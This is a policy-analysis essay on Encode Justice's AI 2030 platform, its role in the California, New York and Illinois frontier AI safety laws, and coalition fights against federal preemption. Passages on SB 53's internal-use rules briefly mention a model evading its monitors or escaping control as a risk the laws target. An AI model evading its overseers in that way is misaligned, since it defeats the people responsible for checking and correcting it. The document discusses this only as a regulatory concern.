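The demands on rights went beyond testing for bias. Revanur and colleagues wrote that even software with no technical bias could do harm if police used it in places they already patrolled too heavily. They wanted developers to look for less discriminatory alternatives, including ones that use no AI.

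Most of the frontier-safety demands come under the last call. The global authority would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware. Each country would track the training of large general-purpose models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable. The research institute, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, was meant to serve both movements by making models "more equitable, controllable, and understandable".

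Only three of the 22 demands dealt mainly with the dangers of such models, so the group's programme had shifted much less by then than Revanur's later account of her own fears might suggest. The largest group of demands concerned disinformation, deepfakes and chatbots, which neither movement had made its main concern. Here the writers moved quickly from one fake recording, which spread two days before an election in Slovakia, to a warning that their generation's trust in institutions could collapse. The party that the recording targeted lost, but they gave no evidence that the recording was the reason.

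More than 300 people had signed about a day after the launch, according to the forum post *AI 2030 AI Policy Roadmap*. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have warned about losing control of AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, also signed, as did Margaret Mitchell, who had criticized the Future of Life Institute's pause letter a year earlier. Mitchell's signature shows that a prominent critic of that letter could accept a programme that mentioned catastrophe, provided it gave substantial attention to present harms.

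A long list of demands also lets people sign because they like parts of it. In the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, praised the "comprehensive approach". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, founder of the Centre for Safe AGI in mainland China, hoped instead that people would turn to a "safety-first approach". Design It For Us, a youth group that had signed, published its own AI platform, which it called "complementary" in The Up and Up's *First look* (2024).

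Encode Justice itself planned to work through the list. Revanur told Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that the list was also "a to-do list for us". Adam Billen, then the group's policy director, thought labels for AI-generated content and rules for political ads had the best prospects. Revanur expected that setting up a global authority would take years and face a lot of resistance.

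The results so far partly match those expectations. Encode campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. It also backed guardrails on AI and nuclear weapons that became law. Both measures overlap with the platform's demands, but neither matches them exactly. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris summit, Encode still cited the 22 recommendations and called the summit a missed opportunity. A global authority was still only an idea in July 2026, when 80,000 Hours noted that OpenAI had recently called for an international governance body. The California safety bills that Encode co-sponsored covered only frontier models, so they did not address the platform's demands on discrimination.

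### Is the choice a false one?

In the October letter and in AI 2030, the group relied on the same argument. It rejected what it called a "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes, and Encode Justice wrote on its home page that "AI factionalism" served no one. It was not alone in this. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had made a similar case in TIME that August. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

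1. AI systems already do documented harm, for example through biased decisions and disinformation.
2. More capable systems may cause a catastrophe.
3. Both dangers grow when companies can release systems that no outsider has checked.
4. Rules that require such checks can therefore reduce both dangers at once.
5. Advocates of either cause should work together, because neither has to give anything up.

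Encode Justice mostly left step 3 unstated, but the argument depends on it. The step holds for general-purpose models, where work on one danger makes work on the other easier. The same model may treat job applicants differently by race and help someone make a weapon, and the company that trains it decides how much to test it. An evaluator with access to the model can test for both problems. An agency that has hired people who understand these systems can assign them to either problem, and a law that protects whistleblowers can cover an employee who reports discrimination as well as one who reports a dangerous capability.

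Step 3 is much weaker for other systems. The usual remedies for an unfair bail score are changes to bail law, police practice and county contracts. Testing whether frontier models can help with pathogens would not help a defendant. A law could still cover both, as the licensing plan would have done, but it would need different experts and tests for each, and most of the savings would disappear.

Another problem with step 5 is that two compatible goals can still compete for the same resources. A legislator can carry only a limited number of bills in a session, and an advocacy group has a limited number of people to send to hearings. A broader bill also has more opponents. Police departments, employers and camera makers could have joined AI companies in opposing a law that licensed both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. If those opponents had demanded cuts, the law's supporters would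 have had to decide which half to protect.

Events that autumn supported both sides of the argument. Five days after the letter, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. An executive order can be long enough to cover all these subjects, but the British summit had less room. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers from frontier models, and one dealt with risks to democracy, human rights and fairness.

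Encode itself has put some AI risks ahead of others. The letter asked for the strictest scrutiny of the most capable systems, which would give the next GPT model much higher priority than an algorithm that scores defendants for bail. In 2026 Revanur told 80,000 Hours that politics is "really all about sequencing", meaning that advocates have to choose what to ask for first. She also said it had been hard to find candidates who would champion action on both catastrophic risk and nearer problems such as job loss and child safety. The "false choice" argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that taking one danger seriously means dismissing the other, but it does little to help a small organization decide which bill to sponsor.

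### The generational argument

Encode Justice could also argue on its own members' behalf, as older organizations could not, that governments owe young people a say because the young will live longest with the results of today's decisions. "It's our generation that's going to inherit the impacts," Revanur told TIME. Some of the group's members were also too young to vote for the people making the rules.

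The argument applies to surveillance, job losses and catastrophe alike, so the group could use it without taking a side in the dispute between the two movements. Revanur supported it with an example from her childhood, telling TIME that lawmakers had taken decades to consider seriously regulating social media, even after the harm to young people was well documented. Her generation had lived with that delay and did not want it repeated with AI.

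The members' youth helped the group get policymakers' attention. In the summer of 2023, Revanur helped organize a letter asking for more young people on AI advisory boards, and soon afterwards she took part in Vice President Kamala Harris's roundtable on AI. But Revanur told the South China Morning Post that members had also encountered "age bias" in how people saw their work.

But a long future does not determine which policy is right. A student who expects to live another 60 years might want stricter rules because she fears a catastrophe, or faster development because she hopes for new medicines. Age is also a poor guide to who suffers most from AI now. A risk score may help keep a 45-year-old man in jail, and his arrest record and lack of money matter more to his case than how many years he has left.

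Encode Justice claimed a "unique stake" for its generation, "more so than any other". In a catastrophe that killed everyone, the young would lose more years than their parents, but their parents would also lose the rest of their lives. If the stake is measured in years lost, a five-year-old has a stronger claim than a college student, and people not yet born may have the most at stake of all. Revanur and colleagues also wrote that their thousand members represented "millions of young people", but having the same number of years ahead does not give one student the right to speak for another.

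## What did Encode gain and concede in the state frontier AI bills?

Encode helped win the first three US state laws on catastrophic AI risk, but all three are much weaker than California's SB 1047, the bill it started with. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them. None applies to the kind of bail software that Revanur founded the group to oppose.

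### What a sponsor does

In California, the outside organizations that sponsor a bill help draft it, negotiate it and recruit supporters for it. The legislator who carries the bill is its author. If a trade association offers to drop its opposition in return for a higher revenue threshold, the sponsors can explain whether they could still support the bill and which companies it would no longer cover. The sponsors have no vote, and the author can overrule them. Their strongest threat is to withdraw their support, which they are unlikely to do when a bill they have worked on for months is close to passing.

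Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was "in the room for a lot of those negotiations" over both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. She said many of the decisions rested with the bills' author, Senator Scott Wiener. She thought organizations usually don't get such an inside role in other states. In New York and Illinois, Encode supported the bills without being a formal sponsor.

Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group. On SB 53, the Secure AI Project, a frontier-safety policy group, replaced the Fund. A California Legislature analysis names the three organizations as SB 53's "source", meaning its sponsors.

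By Revanur's account, Encode's work on SB 1047 included winning over labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating letters of support. A July 2025 press release from Encode AI (2025) quotes all three sponsors of SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode presented the bill as a way to write companies' existing promises into law, while Revanur called it a "common-sense consensus" that would make companies more open about their safety and security practices. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wanted the public to see how developers keep their systems secure. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent most of her statement on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for startups and researchers. These statements show each organization's priorities, but not which clauses it wrote.

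### The four bills side by side

All four bills concern models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost. The three later laws instead put most of their duties on developers with high revenue.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
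| Start date | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits January 2028 |
| Money threshold | Over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures against critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
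| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes, for some employees | None | Yes, for some employees |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Encode's role | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | Supporter | Supporter |

Given these dates, only California's law is in force in December 2026. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, so there is little official evidence yet of how well the law works.

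### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized SB 1047 in its analysis of the bill that followed. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers intended to train a covered model.

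SB 1047 would have let the state limit which models companies could release. If a company's tests showed that a new model gave novices useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the company would have had to add safeguards that reduced the risk to a reasonable level or withhold the model. Under SB 53, the company may release such a model if it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own safety plan.

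SB 1047's fines would also have grown with the size of the model. If the computing for a model cost $100 million, a first offence could have cost the developer $10 million and a repeat offence $30 million. These penalties would have applied when a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Algorithmic-justice advocates had been making much the same point for years about software in courts and welfare offices.

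Newsom convened a working group that month to propose something he could accept, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their final report, published June 17, 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that companies disclose the risks they find and how they deal with them, and it compared AI developers' private knowledge with what tobacco companies once knew about lung cancer. The report also supported incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

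### How SB 53 works

Until that summer, SB 53 had dealt with CalCompute and whistleblowers. In July, Wiener expanded it to carry out the working group's recommendations.

Under the final law, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

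The law makes a company's own promises binding until the company changes them, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the company can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change would at least be public, and the company would have to defend it to customers, journalists and its own staff.

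### What the sponsors gave up in September

The bill lost much of its force in amendments dated September 5, 2025, about a week before the final vote. The committee listed thirteen ways in which its supporters had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. Encode was negotiating at the time under the added strain of subpoenas from OpenAI. These were the main concessions:

- **Fines:** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with just over $500 million in yearly revenue, that is less than one day's income.
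- **Audits:** Outside audits of each company's compliance, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- **Contractors:** Only employees kept whistleblower protection. If a company hires outside specialists to test whether its model can help make a weapon, and then ignores their findings, SB 53 does not protect them when they go to the attorney general.
- **Smaller companies:** The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
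- **Local rules:** Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves.
- **Updating the law:** The attorney general could no longer change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature.
- **Internal use:** Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

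The definitions changed too. According to the committee's July analysis, the bill at that point would have required a company to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to tell California unless someone was hurt or killed as a result.

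The bill's coverage of cyberattacks also narrowed. In July the bill counted a model's ability to assist with an attack as dangerous. The final definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a skilled criminal directs the model at every step. At least one definition became broader, because the threshold for deaths or serious injuries fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

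Revanur focused in her interview on one of these losses, the audits, which she described as "very central to the bill originally". That description fits SB 1047 better than SB 53. The Assembly committee had proposed adding audits to SB 53 only in mid-July, so they were in the bill for less than two months. They would have started four years after the rest of the law, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The loss still mattered, because without auditors the state has to rely mostly on companies and their employees to find out whether companies are following their frameworks.

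The September 5 text, which the legislature passed, left some of the opponents' demands unmet. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. They had also argued that existing whistleblower law was enough and that 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident.

### Who saved the rules on internal use?

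Revanur's main example of what Encode gained in the negotiations is that the law covers models companies use internally. A developer may have its best model write code or run experiments for months before any customer sees it. If the model evades its monitors during that time, rules that apply only at release come too late. Revanur also pointed out in 2026 that the most capable models were not available to the public.

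SB 53 has two main requirements for companies' internal use of their models. A company must explain in its published framework how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. It must also give the state government summaries of its assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

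Revanur told 80,000 Hours that this coverage was "primarily the result of us really negotiating really hard" against an industry that wanted to remove it. The legislative record partly supports her account. In their letter, the business groups called quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. Industry was therefore pushing against the provision, but in the letter the groups objected to the schedule and security of the reports and did not demand that internal use be dropped altogether.

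Other evidence makes Encode's achievement look smaller. The governor's own expert working group had already recommended oversight of internal testing, noting that rules for internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies. The sponsors defended that idea but kept it in a weaker form than in the July bill, which would have made companies publish their assessments.

But the experts had also supported independent evaluation, and the audits were still dropped. Expert support was evidently not enough to protect a provision, so somebody may have had to fight for this one. The committee's analyses do not show whether that was Encode, another sponsor or Wiener himself.

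Revanur also described the result as a secure channel through which lab employees can raise the alarm, which conflates two parts of the law. The confidential channel is for companies' internal-use assessments. A separate provision protects employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who saw the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

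Keeping such assessments private makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone repeat it, but it also leaves the state as the only outside reader. Revanur worries that state offices lack the federal government's expertise and information security, and Encode is now trying to influence how California and New York staff the offices that enforce their laws.

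### New York cuts its bill to fit

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before SB 53 became law. That version was much tougher than SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also protected both employees and contractors who reported problems.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought it into line with California's law.

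The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same list of topics for a company's framework. The maximum fines are a tenth of those in an earlier version, and the whistleblower section has been removed.

New York did improve in some respects on the California law it used as a model. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the law. The office can write rules and consider requiring further reports, so it could add to companies' duties without new legislation. Large developers must also file an ownership statement before operating a frontier model in the state.

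Revanur credited the New York bill's leading legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, and said California's example had made Encode's job in New York easier. She did not describe any clause of the New York bill as Encode's work, though she did describe California's clause on internal use that way.

### Illinois brings back the audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds and added a mandatory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit rules take effect later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

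The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict viewing to its premises and forbid copying. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

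This closes one gap in California's law, because someone outside the company will check whether it keeps its promises, but the company still chooses what to promise. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer with a modest framework could pass every year, while one that promised more and missed a single test might have to publish an embarrassing report. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would face a fine of at most $1 million the first time.

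The Illinois bill also makes it harder for a weak federal rule to substitute for the state's. Each of the three laws allows companies to meet its state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. In Illinois, a federal standard counts only if it also requires comparable outside audits.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, but according to 80,000 Hours it had opposed outside audits during the fight over SB 53. Revanur attributed the change partly to pressure from OpenAI's researchers and partly to outside critics, and was careful not to claim that Encode had caused it.

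### Was SB 53 a weak and easy win?

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi put the sceptics' case to Revanur. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and it might have passed without Encode because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had already made legislators more worried about AI. A weak California law might also become the standard that other states and Congress copy.

The charge of weakness is largely right. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed. Anthropic still saw a purpose in a law, which would stop companies from gaining a competitive advantage by dropping voluntary safety measures. But SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, so it only partly prevents this.

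Revanur conceded that many companies were already writing safety plans. She thinks the more important gain is that states are building offices that could act quickly if the federal government does not. New York's law fits this description better than California's because it creates an office with its own funding and the power to make rules. California gave the work to an emergency agency and left changes in the law's scope to the legislature.

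The bill had advantages that SB 1047 had lacked, since the governor's own experts had supplied its main ideas and a leading AI company backed it. Revanur agreed that it "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". Its passage was still contested. The state senate had approved an earlier version, on CalCompute and whistleblowers, by 37 votes to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 on the final version, which added duties for AI companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it to the end.

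Her better reply is that SB 1047 had made SB 53 possible. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, convened the working group in response, and then signed SB 53, which was based largely on the group's report. The campaign for SB 1047 also gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office and a list of allies to call the next year.

Encode was therefore one of several organizations that helped start the process, but that doesn't mean it caused the result. Revanur herself said SB 1047 might have done some harm by being "too aggressive too soon". We can't tell from the veto whether starting with a transparency bill would have worked better. Such a bill might have passed in 2024, or it might have attracted no attention, and Newsom would never have asked three prominent academics for a report.

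Revanur answered the worry about a low standard by pointing to Illinois, where the legislature had just passed the audit requirement that California dropped. That disproves the strongest form of the worry, since California's weak law did not stop Illinois from going further. Revanur also thinks that Congress might have proposed something worse, perhaps an entirely voluntary scheme, if no state had acted.

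She did not mention what had happened to New York's bill, which is the best evidence for the sceptics. New York's legislature had approved fines ten times as high and protection for contractors, but Hochul had these reduced or removed to match California, which lowered the standard in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also says the changes were made to align the two laws. Newsom had encouraged other states to use SB 53 as a blueprint in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

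California's law may still have helped the RAISE Act survive by giving Governor Hochul, who had doubts about the bill, a version she could accept. If she would otherwise have vetoed it, New York gained a modest law from California's example, but if she would have signed something close to the original, the state lost a strong one. Her memorandum shows that she disliked the original text, which makes a veto somewhat more likely, but it does not show what she would have done without California's law to copy.

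The concessions helped Encode get a law that Governor Newsom would sign, and two other states built on it. Encode probably could not have got much more from him in 2025. Revanur thinks SB 53 was the strongest bill he would have signed, though she has an obvious interest in thinking so. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether he would have accepted a $5 million fine or protection for contractors.

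### Would any of these laws cover a bail algorithm?

Suppose a county scores defendants with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk-assessment tool that adds up points for nine facts about a person. If a man stays in jail because of his score and his lawyer believes the tool is biased, none of the four bills would help him, partly because of how the bills define their terms.

The three enacted laws apply only to foundation models, which they define in the same words. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks. The PSA does one job, using a few facts from court and criminal records. Because it only follows a fixed table of points, it may not count as an AI model under the California and New York definitions, which require a system that can "infer" how to produce its outputs.

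More complex software would also fall far below the computing threshold. If a company built a new tool from the answers of all 18,610 people whom Broward County scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014, it would have about 2.5 million answers, at 137 questions per person. A million operations on each answer would total about 2.5 × 10^12 operations. The threshold is 10^26, roughly 40 trillion times as high. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold and would also have excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train.

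A county that built its own tool would also have no duties in New York or Illinois, however much computing power it used. In both states, a frontier developer must be a "person", a term defined to cover companies, individuals and other nongovernmental groups.

Even without these barriers, the laws would not cover the harm a biased score causes. All three define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A biased score may help keep thousands of people in jail, but it does so through separate hearings, with a judge signing each order. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to one would not change this, because a wrongly high score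 is none of those three things.

If the county replaced its points table with a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, the laws would apply to the company that trained the model, and a little of what it publishes might help the defence. With each release, the company would have to publish a report listing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If the company forbade customers to use the model for bail decisions, the lawyer could show the judge that restriction. But the laws would not require the company to test whether the model scores Black defendants higher, or the county to explain why it used a chatbot.

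SB 53 would also do little for an employee of the company who discovered such a bias, because its whistleblower section protects reports of catastrophic danger and of violations of SB 53. Reports of illegal discrimination may fall under California's older employment law, which protects people who disclose violations of other laws. In 2023, Encode Justice argued that the same rules could serve people worried about either kind of harm. Whistleblower protection was one of the easier places to try this, but SB 53's new protection serves only those worried about catastrophic harm.

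CalCompute is the part of SB 53 closest to algorithmic justice. The law describes CalCompute's purpose as AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and it reserves three of the 14 seats on the planning body for labour organizations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. If the legislature funds the public cluster, researchers could use it to study bias.

The Illinois bill lets only the state regulate frontier models, which could make Encode's older kind of campaign harder. In 2021, Encode members spoke in favour of a ban on police use of facial recognition in Minneapolis. If an Illinois city barred its police from using a frontier model to assess suspects, the seller might argue that the city had overstepped its powers. The city could reply that it was only deciding what its own departments may use. That seems the stronger argument, but the city might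 have to make it in court. Older bail tools would not raise this problem because they are not frontier models.

Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Bail-scoring tools do both. Wiener and the sponsors could have responded by adding rules for such uses, but that risked drawing opposition from courts, police and employers as well as AI companies. They instead addressed his objections by requiring less of frontier developers. The main safeguard for defendants in California is still the separate state law on testing pretrial tools.

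## How has Encode kept allies with different aims together?

Encode has kept its allies together mainly by organizing them against federal preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state AI laws or bars states from making them. The frontier laws Encode helped pass do little for a mother worried about chatbots or a singer worried about voice cloning. But a federal ban broad enough to cancel those laws would probably also cancel the state laws that protect the mother and the singer.

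A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a state could still require reports within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Congress can also impose a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their laws, with or without a federal rule to replace them.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into a budget bill. More than 140 organizations, including groups of Amazon and Google workers, asked House leaders to drop the moratorium, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*. Business associations wanted to keep it. In a joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), they counted more than 1,000 state and local AI bills introduced that year. They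 argued that one strict state affects the whole country, because companies want to sell a single product that complies everywhere.

Encode worked first with state legislators. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists it as an organizer of a June letter from 260 state legislators, along with Mothers Against Media Addiction, Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Transparency Coalition. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota were the lead signers. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* reports that 40 state attorneys general had already objected to preemption in May.

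The Senate then tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money. Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led more than 140 organizations in opposing it. Encode (2025) argued in a press release that a state taking any of the new money would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the coalition's letter on June 28.

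Within two days, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. It cut the ban to five years and exempted child-safety laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The exemption might have drawn away the groups that Encode had brought in, but it was weak because a law against sexual conversations between chatbots and children burdens chatbots on purpose. So does Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance led more than 130 organizations in rejecting the compromise on June 30. Blackburn abandoned it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

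The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Blackburn's change of mind mattered more. Encode can claim some influence over it because she had circulated the coalition's letter, but she made the deal with Cruz after that, and Tennessee's music industry was also pressing her.

### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) dates the first reports of the plan to November 17. The next day President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

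The progressive group Demand Progress convened the largest letter against this attempt, and Encode was one of more than 250 signers (*250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). The AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, which had both criticized frontier-safety advocates in 2023, also signed, as did the Innocence Project, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Service Employees International Union. Most of the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), concerns discrimination, children and accountability, but one sentence warns of AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI Now and DAIR were willing to sign a letter with that warning in it, though the warning gave them little reason to refuse.

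ARI announced a letter from more than 290 state lawmakers in 43 states. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* lists 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, which adds up to only 280 but still shows substantial Republican support. MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption* reports that the National Whistleblower Center led a letter in December whose signers included current and former employees of leading AI companies.

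Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

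The coalition's victories in Congress protected Colorado's power to keep a strong AI law, but the state weakened its law anyway. Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. EPIC objected that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Companies had been pressing for changes well before the lawsuits, so the federal pressure may not have been decisive.

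### Narrower proposals in 2026

After two defeats, supporters of preemption proposed more limited versions. In January, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, published a coalition letter supporting temporary preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not from regulating their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations.

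The draft offered gains to frontier-safety groups, partly to the detriment of their allies. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), about 200 state lawmakers warned that it would override laws against developing AI in ways that discriminate against workers or homebuyers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance and wanted Congress to fix it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had signed the November letter with Encode, called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

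The dispute was partly about whether anyone can separate development from use. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 signers argued that companies can prevent dangerous behaviour only through the way they train a model, so a state that forbids a chatbot to help with bioweapons is regulating its development. This slightly overstates the case, since companies can also filter a model's answers after training, as the signers acknowledged. Their warning about lawsuits was more convincing. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case if it meant years of arguing in court over what "development" means.

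Neither Encode's name nor ARI's is on the June letter, but this is poor evidence that either group wanted the draft to pass. ARI had just run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was fighting hard on preemption, and that opponents of preemption would negotiate only over something stronger than existing state laws.

The improvements she described were to frontier rules, such as more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. Demand Progress and its co-signers wanted far stronger federal protection in every area where Congress would override state laws. A bill with excellent frontier rules but nothing on discrimination could therefore satisfy her but not them.

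The next bill, the FRONTIER Act, created the opposite problem. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate organizations that use AI. They could therefore limit employers' use of biased hiring software, but they probably could not copy Illinois's audits. If this version advanced, Encode would need child-safety and civil-rights groups to defend laws that do little for them.

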